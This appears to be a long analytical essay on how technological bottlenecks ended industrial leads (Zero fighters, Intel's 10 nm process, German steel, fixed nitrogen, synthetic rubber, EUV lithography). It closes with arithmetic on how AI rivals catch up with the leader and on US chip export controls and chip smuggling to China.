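Japan's loss of trained pilots was a separate problem that a better engine would not have solved. Japan trained its naval pilots very well, but only hundreds at a time and later a few thousand a year, while the United States trained tens of thousands. By 1944 inexperienced pilots were flying many Zeros. The lack of a more powerful engine accounts for most of the technical gap from 1943 on and for Japan's failure to close it, but it explains little of what happened in 1942. Even with a 2,000-horsepower fighter, Japan would probably have lost control of the air, though later.

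### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length, such as 14 or 10 nanometres. These names have been marketing labels since at least the 1990s, so transistors per square millimetre are a better basis for comparison. Intel's main rival in manufacturing was TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms.

| Process | Main production began | Finest wire spacing | Million transistors per mm² |
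|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 52 nm | 37.5–44.7 |
| TSMC 16 nm | 2014 | 70 nm | 28.9 |
| TSMC 10 nm | 2017 | 44 nm | 52.5 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 2018 | 40 nm | 91–97 |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 36 nm | 60–101 |

The ranges for Intel reflect different ways of counting. By every method, Intel led in 2014 and TSMC had passed it by 2017. In 2018 TSMC was making chips about twice as dense as any Intel could produce in quantity.

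The industry reached 22 nanometres in 2012 and 14 in 2014. At that pace, Intel's 10-nanometre chips would have arrived in 2016. Intel released one in 2018, a low-power part for the Chinese market with much of the chip switched off. In April of that year, Intel postponed volume production to 2019, and TSMC announced volume production at 7 nanometres.

### Printing lines finer than the light allows

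A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. The closest spacing that it can print in one exposure is

smallest spacing = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best machines in general use had light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives 71 nanometres in theory and about 76 in practice. Machines with extreme-ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres, can print much finer lines, but they arrived years later than the industry had hoped.

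Chipmakers got the spacing between lines below 76 nanometres by patterning the same layer repeatedly. In the main method, engineers print a line, coat it with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on the line's two side walls. They then remove the original line, which leaves two thin lines in its place and halves the spacing to 38 nanometres. Repeating these steps halves it again, to 19.

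TSMC chose a spacing of 40 nanometres for its 7-nanometre process, close to the smallest that one round can produce. Intel chose 36 nanometres, which is only 10% smaller but required two rounds for the finest wires. As of 2017, Intel was the only maker of advanced processors that used the two-round method for its wiring.

Intel's trouble was yield, the share of chips that work. Every additional step can ruin a chip. If each of ten extra steps leaves 99% of the chips intact, about 10% are lost by the end. Small errors in the first round also carry over into the second, so the gaps between lines alternate between too wide and too narrow. Cost by itself was less of a problem. By one estimate, two rounds made a layer three times as expensive as a single exposure with the old machines, while a single extreme-ultraviolet exposure made it four times as expensive.

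### Why TSMC did not get stuck

Like Intel, TSMC used no extreme-ultraviolet light in its first 7-nanometre process. Both companies had the same old machines, so the lack of better ones can't explain why only Intel got stuck. Intel demanded more of the equipment by aiming for 2.7 times the density of its previous generation in a single step. TSMC took two steps of roughly 1.8 times each, about a year apart, and could learn from the first before taking the second.

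Samsung used extreme-ultraviolet light to print wires at 36 nanometres, the same spacing Intel had chosen. Its process went into full production in 2019, the same year as Intel's. Waiting for extreme-ultraviolet machines would therefore not have let Intel meet its 2016 target.

Intel also changed several other things in the same generation, including using cobalt instead of the usual copper for some of the finest wiring. Outsiders can't tell how many chips failed because of the patterning and how many because of the new materials. But Intel set the density target and chose to introduce the patterning and the new materials together.

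The generations before and after 10 nanometres are the best evidence that Intel's problems went beyond old lithography. In September 2013 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that 14-nanometre processors would ship by the end of the year, but the first ones came out in September 2014. The generation after 10 nanometres was also late, even though it used extreme-ultraviolet light, which the 10-nanometre generation had not. By 2020 its problems had led Intel to outsource the production of a graphics processor. Three late generations in a row suggest that Intel planned badly, though they don't show which managers or habits were at fault.

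Repeated patterning probably explains much of how Intel's process failed, but it explains rather little of why Intel lost its lead, because the firm that overtook it faced the same limit.

Even so, Intel's business held up for a while. In 2018 it could not make enough of its old 14-nanometre chips to meet demand. Its competitor AMD, whose processors were made by TSMC, did not release 7-nanometre desktop chips until July 2019, more than a year after TSMC had begun volume production. A forecaster who watched only sales in 2018 would not have seen that Intel had lost its lead.

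### British steel and phosphorus

Britain's steelmakers lost their lead even though nothing they depended on had got worse. Henry Bessemer's process, demonstrated in 1856, made steel cheap by blowing air through molten pig iron to burn off the carbon. It did not remove phosphorus, which makes steel brittle, so it needed ore with very little of it. Britain had access to such ore, but Germany had little of its own. Germany took over part of Lorraine's huge deposits after the war of 1870–71, but that ore contained too much phosphorus for Bessemer's process. The whole ore field, which extends into Luxembourg, holds an estimated 6 billion tonnes of ore containing 28 to 34% iron.

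Two British cousins, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, removed this limit. They replaced the acidic lining of Bessemer's vessel with a basic one made of dolomite. Steelmakers could then add lime without destroying the lining, and the lime bound the phosphorus and carried it off in the slag. The cousins patented the process in 1877 and showed in 1879 that it worked on an industrial scale.

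German steel output rose from 1 million tonnes in 1885 to 10 million in 1905, or about 12% a year, according to the encyclopaedia article *History of the steel industry (1850–1970)*. By the mid-1890s, German firms were selling substantial quantities of rails in Britain. By 1913 the United States and Germany dominated steel exports, and Britain had slipped to third place. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto call the revolution in steelmaking the main way Germany and the United States overtook Britain in certain key industries.

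### Tariffs, large mills and British demand

Germany restored high tariffs in 1879, the same year the Thomas process was shown to work. The University of Toronto notes list other German advantages from the same period, including cartels, close links between industry and science, and investment banks that led the development of heavy industry. Because these overlapped, we can't tell from the timing of German growth which mattered most.

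Webb (1980), in *Tariffs, Cartels, Technology, and Growth in the German Steel Industry*, argues that tariffs and cartels may have raised productivity by making large mills less risky. He illustrates this with a large mill that can produce a unit for 13.9 at best and a small one that can do so for 14.14. If the price alternates between 13 and 15, the large mill makes a profit on average and small mills make a loss. If it alternates between 10 and 18, both make a profit, but small mills with the same total capacity earn more, chiefly because they lose less in the bad years. A cartel that keeps prices steady therefore favours large mills.

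Webb cites an estimate that a Thomas mill needed at least five times as much capital per unit of output as an open-hearth mill, the main alternative. Tariffs and cartels may therefore have helped German firms afford the Thomas process, which let them use their ore. If so, it makes little sense to assign separate shares of the growth to the process and to tariffs and cartels, because either alone would have produced less.

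Tariffs can't fully explain Germany's success in steel. Around 1910–14 Germany produced 14.8 million tons of steel a year and used 9.9 million, so about a third of its output went abroad, where German tariffs gave no direct protection. Cartels could use high prices at home to support cheap exports, but they still needed ore and mills to make the steel.

Efficiency figures weaken the case that phosphorus explains Britain's lost lead in steel. Webb cites calculations by the economic historian Robert Allen, who found German and American steelmakers both about 15% more efficient than British ones in 1907–09. In the earlier stage of making pig iron, British furnaces were 2% more efficient than German ones. Another historian, Donald McCloskey, found almost no difference between British and American productivity in either stage. If Allen is right, the Thomas process is unlikely to explain the 15%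 gap, because the Americans had the same advantage and had built their industry without depending on that process.

Peter Temin's explanation, which Webb also cites, fits both countries. Demand grew more slowly in Britain's traditional markets, so British firms invested less, and their equipment was older and less efficient on average. Unlike many accounts, this explanation does not depend on British managers having been lazy or conservative.

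Phosphorus can explain only part of Britain's fall from first place to third, because the United States would presumably have overtaken Britain even if nobody had found a use for Lorraine's ore. The Thomas process may account for Britain coming third instead of second. It mattered far more to Germany. Without it, German firms would have had to import most of the ore for a tenfold expansion or give up that expansion.

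### What people could have forecast at the time

In each case someone could have identified the limit years before the lead disappeared. The Zero first flew in April 1939, when foreign engines of 2,000 horsepower were already expected, just under four years before aircraft with such engines took the lead. Intel postponed its 14-nanometre chips for the second time in February 2014, about three years before TSMC passed it in transistor density. The Thomas process succeeded in 1879, about 15 years before German rails were selling in Britain and 34 years before the export ranking of 1913.

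The intervals differ partly because rivals had different amounts to build. TSMC already had factories only one step behind Intel's, while German firms had to open mines, build mills and find customers for ten times as much steel. So a forecaster needed to know both what limited the leader and what the rival still had to build.

The best sign that the Zero would lose its lead was that its design left no margin for improvement. Horikoshi had already used up the weight savings, and the successor depended on an engine that did not yet exist. A forecaster in 1940 could have predicted from these facts that Japan would fall behind in a long war, but could hardly have predicted that American pilots would find a way to counter the Zero with their existing aircraft by the autumn of 1942.

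Outsiders had more evidence in Intel's case. By 2017 they knew that Intel was attempting an unusually large increase in density, that it alone was using two rounds of patterning for its wires, and that its previous generation had been late. That was enough to expect a delay, but not one of three years. A broader forecast that all chipmakers would stall until the new machines were ready would have been wrong.

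A forecaster would have found no warning in British figures from 1879, because British steelmaking was not running into any limit. The useful evidence was abroad, in the size of Lorraine's ore field and the reason nobody could make good steel from its ore. The forecaster could have asked which rivals faced a single obstacle and whether anyone was close to removing it. But nobody could have predicted from the ore alone that Germany would also raise tariffs and build large mills.

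These cases can't show how often bottlenecks end leads, because they include only leaders that lost. Estimating that would require a list of leaders with known bottlenecks, drawn up before anyone knew the outcome, and it would include many that stayed ahead. Intel would appear on it several times. Its 14-nanometre process was late but still denser than TSMC's equivalent. After AMD overtook the Pentium 4 in 2005, Intel released a modest Core 2 Duo in July 2006 that scored higher than AMD's chip.

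## Bottlenecks that were overcome, and how long it took

Engineers often get around a limiting input, but the time this takes varies widely, so a forecaster who finds a bottleneck still has to judge how long it will last. American factories made almost none of the main synthetic rubber in 1942 but 670,000 tons of it in 1944. Chipmakers waited more than a decade longer than planned for a bright enough source of extreme-ultraviolet light.

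### Why inventors work on the bottleneck

In 1932 the economist John Hicks wrote that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs. A pound saved on machinery is worth as much as a pound saved on wages, so higher wages give a firm no special reason to look for ways to save labour.

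Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argued that the technology itself explains why engineers work on a particular problem at a particular time. The parts of a complex technology depend on each other, so when one part improves, engineers can see which other part prevents them from using the improvement, and they work on that. The wish to cut costs can't explain their choice, he argued, because firms always want to cut costs.

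In 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited tools made of a new steel that cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing lathes could not run that fast or withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned the lathes' frames, drives and controls over the next decade. Some of the changes went well beyond what the new steel required, such as gears that an operator could change with a lever.

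Rosenberg found that strikes and interrupted supplies directed inventors' attention in a similar way. When war cuts off a material, anyone with a substitute already knows how large the market is. He also suspected that people respond more strongly to the threat of a loss than to the chance of a gain.

Prices probably matter more for a real bottleneck than Salter's objection implies. The larger an input's share of total cost, the more a firm gains by saving a given fraction of it, as with the slow step in Amdahl's law.

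A high price may not last long enough to pay for a workaround. In 1930 the US Army sent Major Dwight Eisenhower to inspect plantations of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Field (2023) recounts in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* that company staff in Texas told him the crop would be profitable if rubber sold for more than 12 cents a pound. The average price was 11.9 cents that year and fell to a low of 3.4 cents in 1932. Eisenhower proposed subsidies for 400,000 acres, but nothing came of it. By 1941 the price was 22.4 cents, but guayule takes four years to mature.

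### Substitution, economy and redesign

Substitution means using another material or process for the same job. It requires a working process, factories to run it, and customers who can use the result. How long it takes depends mostly on how many of these already exist.

Economy in use means getting more out of the same amount of the input. It can begin within weeks because it needs no new factories, but it requires some waste or unimportant use to cut. In September 1942 American officials imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles per hour to save rubber, relying on a study in which tyres lasted four times longer at that speed than at 65. Such a measure works only once, because drivers who are already going slowly can save little more.

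Redesign changes the whole product so that it needs less of the input, as when chipmakers turned to multi-core processors. A redesign can remove a limit that no substitute could, but other parts usually have to change too, and the people responsible for them may not be ready.

### Fixed nitrogen

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat. He estimated that the 163 million acres under wheat yielded 12.7 bushels each, or about 2.07 billion bushels in total, and that the world would need 3.26 billion in thirty years. He thought that little suitable land remained, so the average yield would have to rise to 20 bushels an acre.

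Wheat needs nitrogen but can't use the gas in the air until it is "fixed", meaning combined with other elements in a compound such as sodium nitrate. In a long trial at Rothamsted in England, nitrate and other minerals raised the yield from 11.9 to 36.4 bushels an acre. Crookes calculated this as one extra bushel for every 22.86 pounds of nitrate. At that rate, farmers would need about another 12 million tons of nitrate a year to get 7.3 more bushels from every acre.

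The only large source was a strip of desert in Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year. Cautious local authorities expected its richer deposits to last 20 to 30 years at that rate. Crookes calculated that even if poorer deposits yielded as much again, the total would last no more than four years at the rate he thought necessary.

He proposed making nitrate from air with an electric flame. He calculated from a laboratory experiment that each ton would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A ton would cost £26 with power from steam engines but at most £5 with water power from Niagara, while Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. He added that Niagara alone could supply enough energy for all 12 million tons.

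This is inconsistent with Crookes's own numbers. Making twelve million tons of nitrate at 14,000 kilowatt-hours per ton would take a constant supply of about 19 gigawatts. The entire Niagara River, falling the full height from Lake Erie to Lake Ontario, could provide about 6 gigawatts. A Norwegian company began selling nitrate made by the electric process within about ten years, but at Crookes's efficiency, electricity would have become the next bottleneck.

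The process that eventually supplied most of the world's fixed nitrogen came from Germany, where Fritz Haber demonstrated a small apparatus in 1909 that made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. The reaction is slow at low temperatures, but at high temperatures much of the ammonia breaks down again. Haber used high pressure, which favours ammonia, and a catalyst, which speeds up the reaction.

Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF then had to make this work in a factory. They tested thousands of catalysts to find a cheap one. Hot hydrogen also removed carbon from the steel reactors, causing them to crack. Bosch lined the reactors with soft iron, which contains little carbon, and drilled small holes in the outer steel so that hydrogen seeping through the lining could escape.

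BASF's first plant opened at Oppau in September 1913, fifteen years after Crookes's speech and four years after Haber's demonstration. It was designed to make about 30 tonnes of ammonia a day, which would supply about 9,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. The 12 million tons of nitrate that Crookes wanted contain about 2 million tons of nitrogen, so the plant could meet less than half a percent of the need he had predicted. A forecaster should distinguish the date when a workaround exists from the date when it is large enough to meet the need.

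Germany's nitrogen fixation plant at Oppau opened the year before the First World War, although Rosenberg writes that the Germans perfected the process after the British wartime blockade cut off Chilean nitrate. The blockade better explains why Germany expanded production so fast, including with a larger plant at Leuna in 1917, when it needed nitrogen for explosives as well as fertiliser.

Crookes was right that chemists would have to fix nitrogen from the air. He was less accurate about when Chile's nitrate would run out, since the country still mines it today.

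### American synthetic rubber

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. According to Field, this cut off 97% of the US rubber supply. Americans had used 781,000 long tons in 1941, and the stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000, less than ten months' use at that rate.

The main substitute was GR-S, which chemists make by linking three parts of butadiene with one part of styrene. The polymer-science site PSLC gives these figures for its production:

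| Year | GR-S produced (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives the same figure for 1945 but 3,271 long tons by mid-1942, possibly because somebody swapped two digits. Field puts the wartime total for all synthetic rubber at about 1.34 million long tons. The table adds up to 1.61 million, but it includes the last months of 1945, after the war ended.

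In 1944 the United States made more GR-S, a synthetic rubber, than the 592,000 long tons of natural rubber it had used in 1939. It did this within two years of losing its natural rubber supply because the chemistry was already known. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959) traces the butadiene method to a Russian chemist before the First World War. By 1938 the German firm I.G. Farben had made considerable progress in using essentially the same rubber for tyres, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held rights to it through a patent-sharing agreement. The United States mainly lacked factories, especially for butadiene, which had no other commercial use.

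Private companies had not wanted to risk their own money on a product they might be unable to sell after the war. The government removed that risk by paying for 51 plants, at a cost of about $700 million, and guaranteeing to buy what they produced.

Relying on a single funder also caused much of the delay. Standard Oil first raised synthetic rubber with military planners in January 1939. In November 1940 a proposal for 100,000 tons a year reached Jesse Jones, who ran the federal lending agencies. Jones doubted that the country needed it and cancelled the programme three months later. He then accepted a target of 40,000 tons, but nobody had started building a butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The target rose to 400,000 tons in January 1942 and 845,000 by September. The workaround took five years from Standard Oil's first approach.

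The planners also relied too heavily on untested methods. They first planned to make all the butadiene from petroleum, although it could also be made from alcohol, which distillers knew how to produce from grain. Jones later told a committee of inquiry that he had thought alcohol was only good for drinking. Senators from farming states pressed for the alcohol process, and plants using it supplied 321,000 of the 425,000 long tons of butadiene produced by June 1944. The three largest of the new petroleum plants did not open until that year. Petroleum was cheaper in the long run, but the alcohol plants were simpler to build and began producing sooner.

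Once there was plenty of synthetic rubber, other inputs limited the production of tyres. Manufacturers had to blend GR-S with natural rubber. Experts had advised that only 10% of the total needed to be natural rubber, but by the end of the war the share was about 30%, and truck and aircraft tyres were made entirely of natural rubber. Blends also took longer to process, so mill capacity limited output from January to August 1944. A shortage of workers limited it next, and then, in early 1945, a shortage of carbon black, a powder that strengthens rubber. The War Production Board expected the country to run out of natural rubber in 1946 if the war went on.

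### The extreme-ultraviolet light source

Extreme-ultraviolet light, which prints finer lines than the light used in older machines, took decades to reach chip factories. Japanese researchers had formed images with it by the mid-1980s. When an American industry consortium presented a prototype machine in 2001, its backers expected to use the technology in chip production from about 2005. Samsung announced the first volume production in October 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019.

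A weak light source was the main cause of the delay. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and direct the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. The less light reaches the wafer, the longer each exposure takes, and a factory can't pay for such an expensive machine if it prints only a few wafers an hour.

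The sources that went into production make light from tin. About 50,000 times a second, a laser hits a falling droplet of molten tin and turns it into a hot plasma, which emits the light. Engineers had to increase the power without letting tin spoil the mirror next to the plasma. The Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines, reached roughly these levels:

| Year | Source power |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 watts |
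| 2013 | 50 watts |
| 2014 | 80 watts |
| 2016 | 200 watts (demonstration) |
| 2017 | 250 watts (demonstration) |

At 250 watts, a machine could print about 125 wafers an hour. In the mid-2000s the industry had expected about 115 watts to be enough, but the light-sensitive coatings on the wafers needed more light than planners had assumed. The target more than doubled while engineers were still far below the original one.

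Much of the increase after 2012 came from hitting each tin droplet twice. A weak first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, so the main pulse heats more of the tin. Funding also increased. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to ASML's research over five years, partly for this technology and partly for larger wafers. In 2013 ASML bought the firm that made its light sources.

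Anyone who extrapolated from the years before 2012 would have predicted a much longer wait for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. But earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic, so people had good reason to doubt the new ones. Chipmakers could keep advancing without EUV by using the old machines to pattern each layer several times, although this contributed to Intel losing its lead.

### What made the waits short or long

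The state of the science explains much of the difference in how long these took. Chemists already had a synthetic rubber that worked in tyres, so the remaining work was mostly construction. Nobody had a practical process for fixing nitrogen in 1898, and it took eleven years to find the best one and four more to build a factory. The extreme-ultraviolet case shows that the state of the science can be overestimated. Researchers showed early on that the light could print fine patterns, but they had not yet shown that a source could be bright enough and run all day.

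Money helps most when many people can work at the same time. The American government could build 51 plants in parallel, but no budget would have made guayule mature in less than four years. Engineers working on the light source had to find out what was wrong with each design before they could build a better one. More money lets engineers try several designs at once, but it does much less to shorten each round of testing.

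Urgency also mattered. The United States had no other large supply of rubber after 1942. In contrast, farmers could still buy Chilean nitrate when Oppau opened, and chipmakers had a costly but usable alternative to the new light. A partial workaround makes a stall less likely but also reduces the pressure to find a complete one.

A single large buyer can speed up development by guaranteeing a market, but progress then depends on that buyer's judgement. The delay under Jones was about as long as the construction that followed. Field points out that the government could more simply have stored another 1.34 million long tons of natural rubber before the war, which would have replaced the entire wartime output of synthetic rubber at a fraction of the cost. The stockpile would have had to be about three times its actual size, and natural rubber keeps for three to five years.

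### A limit that still holds

All three workarounds succeeded, and people remember successes more easily than failures. Rosenberg acknowledged that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and claimed only that new constraints have sometimes been beneficial. He also described armourers' failed attempt to keep up with firearms by making thicker plate. In 1588 a French duke's armour weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces, but by the mid-seventeenth century infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

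Plantation rubber in the Amazon is a more recent failure. Rubber trees are native to the region, where they grow wild at about one per acre. Planting them close together raises the yield of each tree. By one rule of thumb, a plantation tree produces about 19 pounds of rubber a year, compared with roughly 3 to 5 for a wild one. But close planting also lets a fungus that causes leaf blight spread easily from tree to tree.

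Henry Ford began planting rubber trees in 1928 on a Brazilian land grant of 2.5 million acres. The blight ruined the plantation, and in 1934 his company exchanged part of the land for a new site, where it planted resistant trees. These produced little rubber, and the blight continued to cause trouble. In 1945 the company sold everything back to Brazil, having lost about $20 million in 17 years. During the war, the U.S. government turned to wild trees. Officials had predicted 120,000 long tons of rubber from Latin America in 1944, but the region supplied 32,800.

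Growers produce rubber in drier areas where the fungus spreads less well, such as parts of São Paulo state, so Field's conclusion that plantations have never succeeded anywhere in the Western Hemisphere is too strong. But almost a century after Ford started, Latin America grows only a few percent of the world's natural rubber, and blight still prevents large plantations in the humid Amazon.

Ford lost less than 3% of what the government spent on synthetic rubber factories, so no one made an effort of that size to overcome the blight. After the war, manufacturers could buy synthetic rubber made in America and natural rubber from Asia, where plantations have remained free of the disease, so few people had a strong reason to keep trying in the Amazon. The blight may be very hard to overcome, but it has probably also lasted because most users of rubber no longer needed a solution.

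## How rivals catch up when the leader slows

The gap between a leader and a rival is roughly the leader's recent rate of progress times the rival's lag. Suppose an AI company gains 15 points a year on a capability index and its nearest rival is four months behind. The gap is a third of 15, or 5 points. Then the leader changes pace, while the rival keeps retracing the leader's path four months later:

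| Leader's new rate | Gap at first | After 2 months | After 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year (no change) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 points a year | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0 (the leader stops) | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 30 points a year | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

In all four cases the lag stays at four months, at least until the rival draws level, so a steady lag is no evidence that the gap isn't closing.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of a rival's lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the rival's present level. The forward-looking lag is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. People usually quote the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking one is a forecast. Suppose the leader stops improving while a rival four months behind continues at the same pace. Two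 months later, the backward-looking lag is still four months, but the rival needs only two more months to catch up.

A rival can also be only a few months behind the leader and still score much lower, if the leader is improving quickly. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), this matched a model that OpenAI had released only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had reached 60 by then, so the leaders had gained 9 points in 3.4 months, a rate of more than 30 a year.

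### Catching up on a fixed budget

A rival may not even need the leader to slow down. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with a small, fixed budget can catch up while the leader raises its spending exponentially, because each increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training. Both start with the same compute, C₀, and both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only the leader spends more each year. After t years the leader's advantage is

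Loss difference = A·[(g_alg·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_alg·g_h·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α)

Each g is a yearly growth factor. Hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year (g_h), algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2.8 (g_alg), and the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 (g_i). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 4-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. A is 1070 and the exponent α is 0.155, both from a scaling law known as Chinchilla. With C₀ at 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly what $1,000 buys, the formula gives these values:

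| Years | Leader's spending on a model | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | about $110 trillion | 0.01 |

After ten years the leader spends 340,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its advantage is less than half its peak. Nobody could spend $110 trillion on a model, so the last row is only an extrapolation from the formula. Gundlach and colleagues also tested a case where the leader's spending stops growing after five years, and found little difference. In the formula, the advantage at ten years would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

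The advantage peaks after

t = ln[ln(g_h·g_alg·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_alg)] / (α·ln g_i)

which is about 3.3 years with these values. The result depends heavily on α. OpenAI's older scaling law has an exponent of 0.057, for which the formula gives about nine years, though Gundlach and colleagues state about ten. The clock starts when the small budget was enough for a leading model. For $1,000 they put that in 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, they expect a peak in the early to mid-2020s.

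Most people use AI models without training any, and the forecasting model predicts faster convergence for them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a user with a fixed budget per unit of text can run a model 9 times larger each year as prices fall. Under the scaling law, a model 10 times larger takes 100 times the compute to train. Such a user can soon afford the largest model available and then has no larger one to move to.

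Their data support this only in part. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text), the best one moved much closer to the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. For models with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts that the gap will peak around 2027, but the largest gap in the data came in 2023–2024. Parameter counts are a poor proxy because developers now train small models on far more text than is optimal under the scaling law, and publish the counts only for open models.

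The theory also covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from text that other models generate, which leading developers increasingly rely on.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

In the Chinchilla formula, loss can never fall below 1.7. Every developer whose compute keeps growing gets close to that floor, so the gap between developers has to close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier paper, proves that the gap closes on every measure with an upper limit, provided more compute never lowers performance. For example, on a test with a maximum score of 100%, a developer whose effective compute grows 4-fold a year will eventually score almost the same as one whose effective compute grows 14-fold.

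Some measures have no upper limit. If one developer's compute C grows b-fold a year and another's a-fold, then after t years log C is about t·log b for the first and t·log a for the second. On a measure proportional to log C, the gap between them keeps widening. Taking the logarithm again gives log t + log log b and log t + log log a, so the gap in log log C stays constant at log(log b / log a), or about 0.66 with the growth rates above.

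So the gap closes on an unbounded measure that grows more slowly than log log C, but some gap remains for ever if the measure grows at least that fast (the proof assumes that growth is reasonably regular). Few useful measures grow more slowly than log log C, because it barely grows itself. Raising compute a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, adds only 0.26 to it.

An AI system's benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but its time horizon can grow without limit. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and an error in any one of them ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. The difference in accuracy is less than one percentage point, but the better system can do tasks ten times as long. Under Chinchilla scaling, even halving the error rate takes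 roughly 90 times as much compute.

Fogelson and colleagues use METR's time horizons to illustrate how a developer can catch up with the leader on a fixed task while falling further behind in time horizon. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, while a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the pace. With the constants in their appendix, the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points around 2026. By March 2033, the leader succeeds on nearly 100% of these tasks and the other developer on 97%, but their time horizons are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours. They call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts.

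Which measure matters depends on the user. A programmer who checks an AI system's work every few hours gains little once the system is nearly always right on tasks of that length, but one who wants to hand over projects lasting months keeps gaining as it handles longer tasks. In chess, the strongest programs may keep improving for decades, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. If a contract goes to whoever has the best model, a tiny advantage is enough to win it every time.

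Both papers assume that improvements in algorithms reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leading firms may keep methods secret, which would slow the others. The gap on a bounded measure would still close eventually as long as some progress is shared. But it can widen for years first, so a forecast for the next two or three years can't rely on the long-run result.

### Who faces the limit

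When a limit holds back every competitor, as heat did with the makers of fast processors, they end up level.

When only the leader faces the limit, a rival can overtake the leader. In the opening example, a rival that kept gaining 15 points a year while the leader gained 6 would be ahead in less than seven months. TSMC overtook Intel, whose trouble with its 10-nanometre process came largely from its own choices.

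The leader's side may also control the supply of the scarce input and withhold it, but this protects the lead only while the leader improves faster than the restricted rival. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and gains 15 points a year, while withholding the input holds the rival to 10. After a year, the gap has doubled to 10 points and the lag has grown from four months to eight. If the leader instead slows to 6 points a year while the rival still gains 10, the original 5-point gap closes in 15 months.

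### American controls on chips for China

The United States has tried to control the supply of AI chips in this way. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*), and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. By May 2026 Nvidia was starting production of the more powerful H200 for Chinese customers, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Forecasting China's supply therefore partly means forecasting policy in both countries, which has changed direction several times in little more than a year.

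China's chipmakers are still behind, and the equipment controls make it harder for them to catch up. They also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. All three main HBM makers are outside China, and the United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Every AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so a Chinese firm that solved one shortage would still have to solve the other.

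Smuggling has loosened the limit considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

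The estimate combines two methods. In the first, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each might handle and got about 700,000. The main weakness is uncertainty about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for 10% to 80%. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000.

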